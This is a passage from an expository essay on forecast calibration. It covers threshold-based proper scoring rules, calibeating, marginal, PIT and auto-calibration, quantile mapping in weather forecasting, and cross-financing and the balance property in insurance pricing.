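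- someone who acts when the event does not happen loses q;
- someone who fails to act when it does happen loses 1 − q;
- the best policy is to act if the probability is above q.

The sum that Alice divided by measures the stakes, and it matters again when we combine several decisions.

We can score a forecast by the loss of a person who follows it. For a single threshold q, this score is crude because all forecasts on the same side of q lead to the same action. The score is proper, meaning that it is a consistent loss for the mean of a yes/no outcome, but it is not strictly proper.

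Usually a forecaster doesn't know which decisions will depend on the forecast. Give each threshold q a weight w(q) that reflects how likely such a decision is and how much is at stake in it. Adding up the losses over all thresholds gives

L(x, 1) = ∫ (1 − q) w(q) dq, for q from x to 1,

L(x, 0) = ∫ q w(q) dq, for q from 0 to x.

The forecast x leads to the wrong decision for everyone whose threshold is x or higher if the event happens, and for everyone with a lower threshold if it does not. The resulting scoring rule is always proper, and it is strictly proper if w is positive almost everywhere. Conversely, apart from some uninteresting exceptions, every proper scoring rule has this form if the weights are general enough. In the notation of Bregman losses, w is the second derivative of the convex function φ.

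A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score, (1 − x)² if the event happens and x² if it does not. The weight 1/(q(1 − q)), which is largest near 0 and 1, gives the logarithmic score, −log x if the event happens and −log(1 − x) if it does not. Levinstein suggests that something like the logarithmic score suits the probability that one's house will burn down, because the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters a lot to someone buying insurance. The fit is imperfect even there, since almost no decision depends on the difference between one in a million and one in ten million. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) uses Schervish's representation to build a score for medical risk models, with weights that reflect their clinical use.

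The thresholds also show what miscalibration costs. Suppose a forecaster says 50% on days when it rains 30% of the time. Anyone with a threshold below 30% acts, and anyone with a threshold above 50% does not, exactly as they would have done with the correct figure. Only people with thresholds between 30% and 50% make the wrong choice. Each of them loses q − 0.3 more than necessary on average, and with Brier weights the total is

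∫ 2(q − 0.3) dq from 0.3 to 0.5 = 0.04,

which equals (0.5 − 0.3)². A well-calibrated forecast causes no such losses.

Calibration also simplifies the comparison of forecasters. Among cases with forecast x, a person with threshold q has an expected loss of (1 − q)x if they do not act and q(1 − x) if they do, and they get the smaller of the two. Averaged over all forecasts, this is

E[min(X, q)] − q · E[Y].

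Since the last term is the same for all forecasters of the same events, the comparison depends only on the distribution of their forecasts. DeGroot and Fienberg's results on refinement imply that one well-calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another if and only if this loss is no higher for the first at any threshold. Without calibration, we would also need to know how often the event follows each forecast.

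A third well-calibrated forecaster says 0% on 9% of days, 100% on another 9%, and 50% on the rest. The table adds the spherical score, a proper scoring rule that gives most weight to thresholds near 50%. Its loss is 1 − p/√(x² + (1 − x)²), where x is the forecast and p is the probability it gave to what happened. Lower numbers are better throughout.

| Forecasts | Loss at threshold 0.5 | Loss at threshold 0.8 | Brier score | Spherical score |
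|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or 90% | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.090 | 0.094 |
| 30% or 70% | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.210 | 0.238 |
| 0%, 50% or 100% | 0.205 | 0.082 | 0.205 | 0.240 |

The 10/90 forecasts are more refined than the 30/70 forecasts, so they must do better in every column. Refinement does not rank the 30/70 forecasts against the 0/50/100 forecasts. People with a threshold of 0.5 should prefer 30/70 and people with a threshold of 0.8 should prefer 0/50/100, which is why the Brier and spherical scores rank the two in opposite orders.

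### What was new in 1989

DeGroot and Fienberg stated the condition, under the same name, for a joint distribution six years before Schervish, and Dawid published a version for sequences in 1982. Shuford, Albert and Massengill had already published a representation of scores built from two-action decisions in 1966. Schervish extended this approach to essentially all proper scoring rules and used them to compare forecasters in general, whether or not they are well calibrated. Wüthrich and Ziegel's attribution is fair if it credits Schervish with bringing calibration into a general theory of forecast comparison, but not if it credits him with introducing the condition.

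The step from yes/no to real-valued outcomes is also less clear-cut than the attribution suggests. Dawid notes at the end of the proof that the theorem holds for any numerical outcomes whose variance stays bounded, as long as each forecast is the conditional mean. The condition E[Y | X] = X became a requirement on a price or an economic forecast only later.

The mean determines the whole distribution of a yes/no outcome, but not that of a claim cost. Among 1,000 policies, a mean of 300 could come from 300 claims of 1,000 or from three claims of 100,000. Schervish's users need only the probability, but users who forecast a real-valued outcome Y can rely on the mean alone only if their gain from acting is linear in Y. Someone who can buy an asset worth Y at a price θ gains Y − θ, so they need only the mean to decide whether to buy. Someone who goes bankrupt if Y exceeds some level needs to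 know more about its distribution. Krüger and Ziegel later used the convex order, which extends refinement to real-valued forecasts, to compare auto-calibrated forecasts of means.

### Calibration without skill

In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued that calibration is a poor way to judge forecasters. It can't be used to choose between coherent forecasters in the long run, because by Dawid's theorem each is already certain of being calibrated, and in the short run it gives forecasters a reason to misstate what they believe.

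A two-day example shows the second problem. A forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 90% on the first day and 10% on the second, independently. The calibration score is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of rain on days with that forecast. If the forecaster reports these beliefs honestly, each forecast forms its own group of one day, and the expected score is 0.09. If the forecaster says 50% on both days, the two days form one group, and the expected score is 0.045. The dishonest forecasts look better calibrated even though they contain less information, but their expected Brier score rises from 0.09 to 0.25.

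In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does. The method has to use random numbers. If the forecasts followed a fixed rule, an opponent who knew it could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, making every forecast wrong by at least 50 percentage points. Random forecasts prevent this as long as the opponent has to choose the weather before seeing the number drawn. The result strengthened the case against calibration as a test of skill, because it showed that a good long-run calibration record doesn't prove that a forecaster knows anything about the weather.

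Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, accept that conclusion and recommend the Brier score as the test of expertise. Like Sanders, they divide it into a calibration score and a refinement score, which is the average variance of outcomes among days with the same forecast. In their example, it rains on every odd day and never on even days. The table gives the scores after any even number of days.

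| Forecast on odd days | Forecast on even days | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The constant forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella. The 75/25 forecaster is miscalibrated but has recognised the pattern, and all that is wrong is the numbers attached to the two kinds of day. (Dawid's wider test would also expose the constant forecast, since someone could select the odd days in advance.)

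With hindsight, the 75/25 forecasts are easy to repair by replacing each number with the frequency of rain that followed it. Foster and Hart show that a forecaster can achieve the same improvement day by day, using only past data. For example, each time the original forecast is 75%, the forecaster instead announces the share of rainy days among all earlier days with a forecast of 75%. In the 75/25 example, the corrected forecasts are right every day from the third day on. In general, the Brier score of the corrected forecasts is in the long run no higher than the refinement score of the original ones, even if an adversary chooses both the weather and the original forecasts. Foster and Hart call this "calibeating", which means beating a forecaster's Brier score by that forecaster's calibration score.

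Calibeating doesn't improve the constant forecast of 50%. All its days are in one group, where the running share of rainy days stays close to 50%, so the Brier score stays close to 0.25. Calibeating keeps the expertise in how a forecaster sorts the days but can't add any. The corrected forecasts may be miscalibrated, so Foster and Hart also give a procedure, again with random numbers, that calibeats the original forecaster and is guaranteed to be calibrated.

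This work used squared error. Foster and Hart (2025), in *Proper Calibeating*, find that the calibration guarantees also hold for other proper scoring rules, but the calibeating guarantees may not. If a rule's losses are bounded, its calibration score is at most a constant times the square root of the quadratic calibration score, so it goes to zero whenever the quadratic score does. In terms of Schervish's thresholds, as forecasts approach the true frequencies, fewer people have a threshold between the two. The result doesn't cover the logarithmic score, whose losses are unbounded. If it rains after a forecast of 0%, the loss is infinite.

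Calibeating does not carry over because it also involves refinement, which different rules measure differently. For example, the earlier 30/70 and 0/50/100 forecasts are both perfectly calibrated, but 0/50/100 has the lower Brier score and the higher spherical score. It therefore calibeats 30/70 under the Brier score but not under the spherical score. Foster and Hart's counterexample also uses two perfectly calibrated forecasters and the spherical score.

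They also show how to restore the guarantee. The simple running average calibeats under every proper scoring rule whose losses change smoothly enough with the forecast, though not under every bounded one. To cover all bounded rules, they use a random procedure that groups days by both the original and the new forecast and calibeats that finer grouping.

Their last result concerns a user who always takes the action that would be best if the forecast were correct. The user's regret is how much more they would have gained by choosing, for each forecast value, the action that turned out best on average. This regret equals the calibration score under the scoring rule for that decision problem. A calibrated sequence of forecasts therefore leaves no regret of this kind in the long run for any user with bounded gains and losses, even if the forecaster knew nothing about the weather.

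## How auto-calibration differs from marginal calibration

A forecast of a yes/no event is a single probability, but a forecaster of rainfall or claim costs can issue a full predictive distribution. F(y) then stands for the probability that the forecaster gives to an outcome of at most y. Since F changes from case to case, it is random, just as the point forecast X is. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, called such forecasts marginally calibrated if the average forecast distribution equals the overall distribution of outcomes:

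E[F(y)] = P(Y ≤ y) for every y.

Marginal calibration requires that if more than 10 mm of rain falls on 5% of days, the forecast probabilities of more than 10 mm average 5%. In weather forecasting, this means the forecast climate matches the actual climate. The 2007 definition compares long-run averages in an infinite sequence of forecasts. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, gave the version used here, for a single case drawn at random.

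### Averaging over forecasts

Auto-calibration of a predictive distribution, in Tsyplakov's original sense, is the condition

P(Y ≤ y | F) = F(y) for every y, almost surely.

Among all cases with the same forecast distribution, the outcomes must follow that distribution. Marginal calibration follows by averaging both sides over the forecasts and using the tower property:

P(Y ≤ y) = E[P(Y ≤ y | F)] = E[F(y)].

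For a point forecast, taking the expectation of both sides of E[Y | X] = X gives E[Y] = E[X], which is global unbiasedness. This requires only a single number to match, whereas marginal calibration requires a whole distribution to match. For an insurer, global unbiasedness means that total premiums equal total expected claims, however the premiums are divided among customers.

Tsyplakov (2013), in *Evaluation of Probabilistic Forecasts*, notes that if X is the mean of F, marginal calibration implies global unbiasedness. This follows because the mean of the average distribution is the average of the means. Global unbiasedness does not imply marginal calibration, since a forecaster can always state the right mean but with too narrow a spread. For yes/no outcomes the two conditions are equivalent, because the probability of a "yes" determines the whole distribution.

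### Errors that cancel

Suppose half of all days have a 20% chance of rain and the other half have an 80% chance. One forecaster announces the correct chance each day. Another announces 80% on the 20% days and 20% on the 80% days.

| Kind of day | Chance of rain | Correct forecast | Reversed forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly dry | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Mostly wet | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

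Both forecasters are marginally calibrated, because their forecasts average 50% and it rains on half of all days. But it rains on only 20% of the days for which the second forecaster says 80%. These reversed forecasts have a Brier score of 0.52, which is worse than the 0.25 for a constant forecast of 50%. The correct forecasts score 0.16.

The two forecasters say 20% equally often, and likewise 80%, so we can't distinguish them by comparing all forecasts with all outcomes. To distinguish them, we have to match each forecast with its own outcome, which marginal calibration doesn't do.

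Gneiting and colleagues give an example of the same kind for a continuous outcome. Each day has a true mean M, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is normal with mean M and variance 1. A "sign-biased" forecaster issues a normal distribution with mean −M and variance 1. Positive and negative values of M are equally common, so the average forecast distribution is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, the same as the distribution of outcomes. But when the point forecast is x, the average outcome is −x. The forecaster's mean squared error is 5, compared with 1 for someone who forecasts M and 2 for someone who always forecasts 0.

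A forecast can be marginally calibrated without being auto-calibrated even when it has no sign error. Resin and colleagues draw a random sample from a fixed distribution and use it as the forecast of a new, independent outcome from the same distribution. For example, two rolls of a die can serve as the forecast of the next roll. If they show 4 and 6, the forecast gives each of these faces a probability of ½ and has a mean of 5. Over many repetitions every face gets an average probability of 1/6, so the forecast is marginally calibrated. But the next roll averages 3.5 whatever the first two rolls were, so the recalibration curve is flat. The forecast mean has a mean squared error of 4.38, which is 50% higher than the 2.92 of a constant forecast of 3.5.

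With n practice rolls the excess error is 2.92/n, so it is small when the sample is large. But small samples are common. Weather services, for example, run their models a limited number of times from slightly different starting conditions and treat the results, called an ensemble, as a sample of possible outcomes. Resin and colleagues say that the practical relevance of their example "can hardly be overstated", because generative neural networks and simulation methods in statistics also produce forecasts by sampling.

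Marginally calibrated forecasts can badly underestimate rare, large losses. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the outcome has an exponential distribution whose rate varies from case to case. A "misinformed" forecaster also issues an exponential distribution, but draws its rate from the same distribution as the true rate and independently of it. The average forecast distribution therefore matches the distribution of outcomes at every threshold. If the rates have a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance ½, and claims are measured in thousands, the average claim is 2 and 2.8% of claims exceed 10. Those claims exceed 10 by an average of 12, but the misinformed forecasts for the same cases predict an average excess of 2. A forecaster who knew the true rates would have predicted 12, so selecting cases by outcome does not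 by itself explain the gap.

### Why good point forecasts vary less than outcomes

Marginal calibration requires the average of the predictive distributions F, including the spread inside each of them, to match the distribution of the outcomes. It does not require the point forecasts themselves to have that distribution, and auto-calibrated point forecasts nearly always vary less than the outcomes do.

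For outcomes with finite variance, the total variance splits into the variance between groups with the same forecast and the average variance within them:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)].

Under auto-calibration E[Y | X] is X, so

Var(Y) = Var(X) + E[Var(Y | X)].

In Gatti's example with three types of case, suppose again that each case costs either nothing or twice its type's mean. The true means of 2, 6 and 10 have a variance of 11. Within the types, the costs have variances of 4, 36 and 100, which average 36 when weighted by the types' shares. The total variance of the costs is therefore 11 + 36 = 47.

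If an auto-calibrated forecast X has the same distribution as the outcome Y, then Var(X) = Var(Y), so the last term, E[Var(Y | X)], must be zero. The outcome then doesn't vary among cases with the same forecast, and since its average among those cases is X, it always equals X. Therefore only a perfect forecast can be both auto-calibrated and marginally calibrated.

A full predictive distribution includes the missing variance. In the example with normal outcomes, the ideal forecast is a distribution with mean M and variance 1. M also has variance 1, so the average forecast distribution has variance 1 + 1 = 2, the same as the outcomes.

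### Quantile mapping

Weather and climate researchers often do make forecasts match the distribution of outcomes. *Generative climate downscaling enables high-resolution compound risk assessment by preserving multivariate dependencies* (2026) describes quantile mapping as one of the simplest and most widely used corrections for model bias, and applies it separately to each variable at each grid point. Let H be the distribution function of past forecasts and G that of past observations. The corrected forecast, in the formula of *Parametric post-processing of dual-resolution precipitation forecasts* (2022), is

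x* = G⁻¹(H(x)).

A forecast that exceeds 90% of past forecasts thus becomes the value that exceeds 90% of past observations. The formula does not depend on which observation followed which forecast. If H and G are continuous, the corrected forecasts have the same distribution as the outcomes, so by the variance identity they can't be auto-calibrated unless they are perfect.

Suppose that daily maximum temperatures and their forecasts are jointly normal, both with a mean of 20°C. The temperatures have a standard deviation of 5°C, and the forecasts are auto-calibrated with a standard deviation of 3°C. Quantile mapping multiplies every forecast's deviation from 20°C by 5/3, which turns a forecast of 26°C into 30°C and a forecast of 14°C into 10°C. Temperatures on days with a mapped forecast of 30°C still average 26°C, because these are the days that had a forecast of 26°C before the mapping.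 The mean squared error rises from 16 to 20.

Someone who wants to know how often it gets hot may still prefer the stretched forecasts. In this example, the temperature exceeds 30°C on 2.3% of days, but only 0.04% of the original forecasts are that high. The stretched forecasts exceed 30°C with the right frequency, though possibly on the wrong days.

*Improved rainfall forecasts in daily use over East Africa* (2025) gives an example in which forecasts of around 4 mm per hour are as rare as measurements of around 6 mm per hour, so quantile mapping changes 4 into 6. The paper lists as a weakness that a forecast of 4 can be followed by a range of amounts rather than always by 6. A forecast of the mean only needs those amounts to average 6, but quantile mapping does not ensure that they do. It can still improve badly biased raw forecasts. The same paper cites work in Ethiopia in which quantile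 mapping, combined with forecasts from several models, gave useful rainfall forecasts up to nine days ahead.

Quantile mapping also makes more sense for individual ensemble members than for a forecast of the mean. Each member is supposed to be a possible outcome, so its long-run distribution should match that of the outcomes. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) examines an ensemble whose members vary twice as much over time as the weather. All variables are jointly normal, and the ensemble predicts the weather exactly as well as it predicts one of its own members. In this case, quantile mapping halves all deviations from the mean and makes the ensemble reliable. Outside such special cases, matching the long-run distribution doesn't guarantee a reliable forecast, because it doesn't determine how well the members follow the weather from day to day.

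### Probabilistic calibration

Another common check uses the probability integral transform (PIT), F(Y), which gives the position of the outcome Y within its forecast distribution F. An outcome at the forecast median has a PIT of 0.5, and one at the forecast's 90% point has a PIT of 0.9. A forecast is probabilistically calibrated, or PIT calibrated, if the PIT is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. (If F has jumps, the PIT is a random number between the values of F just below and at the outcome.) Prediction intervals then contain the outcome at their stated rate on average, so 90% intervals contain it 90% of the time.

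Tsyplakov distinguishes marginal calibration from PIT calibration by what the forecaster is asked to report. Marginal calibration applies to tasks like the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which fixes ranges for an economic indicator and asks experts for the probabilities. PIT calibration suits the opposite task, in which the probabilities are fixed and the forecaster chooses the bounds.

Auto-calibration implies PIT calibration as well. Among cases with the same forecast F, the outcomes follow F, so the PIT is uniform in each group and therefore overall. But PIT calibration and marginal calibration do not imply each other.

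One counterexample is the "unfocused" forecaster of Gneiting and colleagues. The outcome is again normal with mean M and variance 1. The forecaster knows M but mixes the correct distribution in equal parts with a copy shifted up or down by 1, choosing the direction at random. The outcome falls below the forecast median with probability 69% when the shift is upwards and the median is M + 0.5, and with probability 31% when the shift is downwards and the median is M − 0.5. These probabilities average 50%, and the errors cancel in the same way at every other quantile, so the forecast is PIT calibrated. It is not marginally calibrated, because the shifts give the average forecast distribution a variance of 2.5 instead of 2. Its mean is not auto-calibrated either, because the outcome averages about 1.62 when the point forecast is 2.

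For the opposite case, Gneiting and Resin use a "lopsided" forecaster, who starts from the correct normal distribution and moves probability from one side of M to the other, again in a random direction. Suppose the forecaster gives one side 85% and the other 15%. The changes cancel over the two directions, so the forecast is marginally calibrated. But the outcome falls on each side of M half the time, so the central 70% prediction intervals contain only 41% of outcomes.

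Gneiting and colleagues were worried about how much forecasters relied on the PIT. They simulated 10,000 forecasts from each of four forecasters, one of which was the unfocused forecaster. The ideal forecaster states the correct distribution, and the climatological forecaster always states the overall distribution of outcomes. Hamill's forecaster, named after the meteorologist who devised a similar example, assigns each forecast at random to one of three students. One student forecasts 0.5 too high, one forecasts 0.5 too low, and one uses a variance of 1.69 instead of 1.

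| Forecaster | Outcomes inside 90% intervals | Average width of these intervals | Marginally calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | Yes |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | Yes |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | No |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | No |

The PIT histograms of all four forecasters looked flat. (Hamill's forecaster isn't exactly PIT calibrated, but the distribution of its PIT differs from uniform by at most 0.0032.) A plot of the average forecast distribution minus the observed one showed that the last two forecasters were not marginally calibrated. The plot could not distinguish the ideal forecaster from the climatological one, because both are auto-calibrated and differ only in how much information they use.

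### Yes/no outcomes and threshold calibration

For yes/no outcomes, PIT calibration is no longer a weak condition. Gneiting and Ranjan proved that it is then equivalent to auto-calibration. Let x be the forecast probability of rain. The PIT is a random number between 0 and 1 − x on a dry day and between 1 − x and 1 on a rainy day. If it rains on a share m(x) of the days with this forecast, the density of the PIT on those days is (1 − m(x))/(1 − x) below the point 1 − x and m(x)/x above it. At that point the density jumps by

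(m(x) − x) / (x(1 − x)).

The PIT density jumps at a different place for each forecast value, so errors at one value can't cancel errors at another. The overall density is flat only if every jump is zero, which requires m(x) = x for every forecast value x. The reversed rain forecasts are marginally calibrated, but the PIT detects their error because its density is 2.125 below 0.2 and above 0.8, and 0.25 in between.

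Any real-valued outcome also gives rise to many yes/no outcomes, one for each threshold t: is Y at most t or not? The number F(t) is a point forecast for that question. Marginal calibration requires each of these forecasts to be globally unbiased. Threshold calibration requires each of them to be auto-calibrated:

P(Y ≤ t | F(t)) = F(t) for every t, almost surely.

Threshold calibration requires that, among all days with a 30% forecast chance of at most 5 mm of rain, 30% have at most 5 mm, and that the same hold for every other amount and probability. Averaging this condition over F(t), the forecast probability of at most t mm, gives marginal calibration. Threshold calibration is still weaker than auto-calibration of F, because it groups forecasts by their probability at one threshold at a time, and forecasts in the same group can differ at other thresholds.

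A forecast can be marginally, PIT and threshold calibrated and still have the wrong mean. Gneiting and Resin constructed such a forecast for an outcome with three possible values, here 1, 2 and 3. The forecast is always one of three distributions, which are equally common.

| Forecast probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 | Actual probabilities | Forecast mean | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% | 1.75 | 1.9 |
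| 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% | 2 | 2 |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% | 2.25 | 2.1 |

The forecasts in the first two rows both give an outcome of at most 2 a probability of 75%. The actual probabilities are 60% and 90%, which average 75%, so threshold calibration holds at 2. Similar cancellations occur at the other thresholds and in the PIT. But the forecast means are wrong in two of the three rows, so a forecaster who passes all these checks may still need to correct the point forecasts.

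The weaker conditions remain in use because auto-calibration of a full distribution is hard to check. Resin and colleagues consider checking it very difficult, if not impossible, for real-valued outcomes, because a forecaster may never issue the same distribution twice. Checking marginal calibration only requires comparing two curves, the average forecast distribution and the observed distribution. Tsyplakov objected in the 2011 comment on this work that it failed to emphasise the conditional nature of calibration, and the reversed rain forecasts support the objection. Marginal calibration is useful for rejecting forecasts, but when forecasts pass, a user still has little evidence that any particular one is reliable.

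### From distributions to point forecasts

The quantiles of an auto-calibrated F, like its mean, match those of the outcomes for which F is forecast. If several continuous forecast distributions all have their 90% quantile at 500, then 90% of the outcomes are at most 500 for each distribution, and therefore for the whole group.

The variance is the exception mentioned earlier. The ideal forecaster of normal outcomes always states a variance of 1, but the outcomes grouped by that forecast have a variance of 2 because their means differ. Gneiting and Resin note that the standard deviation and the interquartile range fail in the same example. Grouping by both the stated mean and the stated variance fixes this, because the means then no longer differ within a group.

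Resin and colleagues extend the result for means and quantiles to any feature of a distribution that is preserved under mixing. A feature is preserved if, whenever all the distributions in a mixture share the same value of it, the mixture has that value too. Means, quantiles and the probability of exceeding a threshold have this property.

### Other uses of "marginal calibration"

Some machine learning papers use the term "marginal calibration" for a different condition. Resin and colleagues point out that Marx and colleagues (2023) use it for what others call class-wise calibration, which applies to outcomes in several classes, such as sun, cloud and rain. A forecast meets this condition if, for each class separately, the class occurs with frequency p among all cases in which the forecaster gives it probability p.

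Class-wise calibration is conditional on the forecast probability. It implies marginal calibration in the sense of Gneiting and colleagues, but the converse does not hold. With only two classes, class-wise calibration is the same as auto-calibration. The reversed rain forecasts are therefore marginally calibrated in the statistical sense but not in the machine-learning sense.

"Marginal" can also mean an average over inputs. Pion and Vazquez (2025), in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, study models that predict an unknown function from a limited number of its values. They draw a new input at random and require the prediction intervals to contain the function's value at the stated rate, or the PIT to be uniform. For example, intervals that contain the value 100% of the time for half of the inputs and 80% of the time for the other half have an average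 coverage of 90%. Design-marginal calibration is a form of probabilistic calibration and does not require the average forecast distribution to match the distribution of outcomes.

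## Auto-calibration as the absence of cross-financing

For an insurer, Y is what a policy costs in claims and X is its pure premium, the part of the price that covers expected claims, before expenses, capital costs and profit are added. Under the condition E[Y | X] = X, every price cohort, meaning all policies with the same premium, pays for its own expected claims. In *Autocalibration and Tweedie-Dominance for Insurance Pricing with Machine Learning*, Charpentier, Denuit and Trufin (2021) describe this as financial equilibrium at a local level and for the whole portfolio. Wüthrich and Ziegel call such cohorts self-financing. A price list has systematic cross-financing if the insurer charges some customers too little and makes up for it by charging others too much.

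The word "systematic" excludes differences due to luck. In any one year, some cohorts cost more than they pay and others cost less, and the purpose of insurance is to even out such differences. Cross-financing concerns expected costs, so it does not average out over the years.

Suppose an insurer charges the three types of policy from Gatti's example 3, 6 and 8.

| Type | Share of policies | Expected cost | Premium | Overpayment | Overpayment times share |
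|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 1/4 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1/4 | 10 | 8 | −2 | −0.5 |
| All | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Premiums and costs both average 5, so the insurer breaks even. Wüthrich (2022), in *Model Selection with Gini Indices under Auto-Calibration*, calls this property, global unbiasedness, a minimal requirement in insurance pricing. But type A overpays by 1 and type C underpays by 2, which transfers an average of 0.5 per policy, taken over all policies, from A to C.

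### Losing overcharged customers

The insurer in this example breaks even only while its mix of customers stays the same. If a rival offers type A a premium of 2.5, those customers gain by switching and the rival earns 0.5 on each. The first insurer keeps types B and C, who pay 7 and cost 8 on average. It is left with the customers it undercharges, which economists call adverse selection.

Auto-calibrated prices protect against one form of it. If the chance that a customer stays depends only on the premium, then

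E[Y | X, customer stays] = E[Y | X] = X,

and the remaining portfolio is still auto-calibrated. With premiums of 2, 8 and 8, for example, the insurer could lose every customer of type A and still break even on the others. Global unbiasedness offers no such protection.

Insurers compete for each other's customers on price. *Customer Price Sensitivities in Competitive Automobile Insurance Markets* (2021), a study of renewals at a large Dutch motor insurer from 2017 to 2019, reports that insurers take rivals' premiums into account in their renewal offers. It measures an offer's competitiveness by its relative distance from the cheapest rival offer. If the renewal offer is 500 and the cheapest rival offer is 400, that distance is −20%.

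*Competing under Information Heterogeneity* (Cosconati, Xin and colleagues, 2026) found that Italian motor insurers also differ substantially in the precision of their risk ratings. An insurer with precise ratings can identify good risks whom a less precise competitor overcharges. However, an earlier version presented by Xin, *Competing on Information in Selection Markets*, found that insurers with less accurate ratings tended to have more efficient cost structures, which may let them keep customers whose pure premiums are too high. The Italian and Dutch evidence therefore makes the threat plausible, but it doesn't measure how many customers an insurer loses through miscalibration.

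### The balance property

Actuaries have long checked a simpler condition. A fitting method has the balance property if total premiums always equal total claims in the data used for fitting:

Σ VᵢXᵢ = Σ VᵢYᵢ,

where the sum runs over all policies i, and V is the exposure. The idea goes back to the 1960s, when Robert Bailey and Jan Jung independently proposed price lists in which premiums match claims for every level of every rating factor, such as each age group and each type of car.

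Generalised linear models (GLMs) can have the same property. According to Charpentier and colleagues, this became clear in the late 1980s and helped GLMs to gain wide acceptance among actuaries. In a GLM, a function g of the forecast, called the link, is a weighted sum of the features. If the link is the logarithm, the premium is a base rate multiplied by one factor for each feature. Wüthrich (2026), in *The Balance Property*, gives the equations that the maximum likelihood fit has to solve. There is one for each feature j:

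Σ Vᵢ (Xᵢ − Yᵢ) Zᵢⱼ / (s(Xᵢ) g′(Xᵢ)) = 0.

Here s(x) describes how the variance of a claim depends on its mean x. The canonical link is the one for which s(x)g′(x) = 1, so the denominator disappears. The intercept counts as a feature that equals 1 for every policy, so its equation then makes total premiums equal total claims. For a yes/no feature, the equation makes total premiums equal total claims among the policies that have the feature.

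For claim counts with a Poisson distribution, the variance equals the mean, so s(x) = x. The logarithm has derivative 1/x and is therefore the canonical link. For claim sizes, actuaries often use a gamma distribution, for which s(x) = x². With a logarithmic link the denominator is then x, and relative errors cancel instead of absolute ones. For example, a claim of 150 is 50% above a premium of 100, and a claim of 500 is 50% below a premium of 1,000. These two errors cancel in the gamma equation, although premiums total 1,100 and claims only 650. *The Balance Property* (Denuit, Robert and Wüthrich, 2026) names this combination as one for which balance fails, and reports that the industry's usual remedy is to shift the intercept.

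Machine learning methods generally lack the balance property. According to Charpentier and colleagues, neural networks and boosted trees (sums of many small decision trees) tend to underestimate total claims significantly, even in the training data. In *Convex and Lorenz orders under balance correction in nonlife insurance pricing*, Denuit and Trufin (2024) conclude that such forecasts do not qualify as pure premiums.

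The usual explanation is early stopping. Analysts fit a network in many small steps that each reduce the loss, and stop when the loss on separate validation data no longer falls. This prevents the network from learning noise, but the equation for the intercept usually doesn't hold yet when they stop. In *One-Shot Individual Claims Reserving* (2026), which forecasts the remaining cost of accidents, the linear regressions have the balance property, but the networks, fitted with early stopping, do not.

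Charpentier and colleagues also blame the loss function. Apart from terms that do not involve the forecast, half the expected Poisson deviance is

E[X] − E[Y log X].

Lower premiums reduce the first term, so a forecast that is too low overall can beat an unbiased one if it follows the claims more closely. This is true, but multiplying all premiums by the same constant c changes the expression to

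c E[X] − E[Y] log c − E[Y log X],

which is smallest at c = E[Y]/E[X], exactly where total premiums match total claims. Removing the overall bias by rescaling thus always improves the deviance. The loss function tolerates bias but doesn't reward it, which makes early stopping the more convincing explanation.

### Balanced premiums with cross-financing

A model can have the balance property and still misprice every cohort. The next table shows four equal-sized groups of drivers and their premiums from a Poisson GLM with a logarithmic link, one factor for age and one for the car. The sample is large enough that sampling error is negligible.

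| Driver and car | Expected cost | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| Older driver, small car | 40 | 25 |
| Older driver, powerful car | 60 | 75 |
| Younger driver, small car | 60 | 75 |
| Younger driver, powerful car | 240 | 225 |

The model starts from a premium of 25 and multiplies it by 3 for a younger driver and by 3 for a powerful car. Its premiums match average costs for all drivers together (100), older drivers (50), younger drivers (150), small cars (50) and powerful cars (150), so they would have satisfied Bailey and Jung. But drivers who pay 25 cost 40 on average, those who pay 75 cost 60, and those who pay 225 cost 240.

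The errors arise because young drivers with powerful cars are more dangerous than the two factors imply. The equations require totals to match for each feature separately, but not for each price cohort. As with ordinary least squares, the totals match in the fitting data however poor the model is, so balance is not evidence that the model is right.

Auto-calibration within the fitting sample implies balance, because self-financing cohorts add up to a self-financing portfolio. But neither property in that sample is much evidence that the prices will suit new policies. For example, an insurer could set each customer's premium equal to that customer's claims last year. If no two customers had the same claims, every cohort would contain one policy and break even exactly on last year's claims, but the premiums would be poor predictions of next year's.

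### Policies with different exposures

So far every policy has counted equally. In practice some policies run for a full year and others for a few months, so X and Y are amounts per year of cover. For a policy with exposure V, the premium is VX and the claims cost is VY. In the guide to model validation, Wüthrich shows that calibration then depends on how we average.

Suppose half of the policies with an annual premium of 1 run for a full year and the other half for six months.

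| Policy | Exposure | Cost per year | Total premium | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-year | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Half-year | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Both together | 1.5 | | 1.5 | 1.4 |

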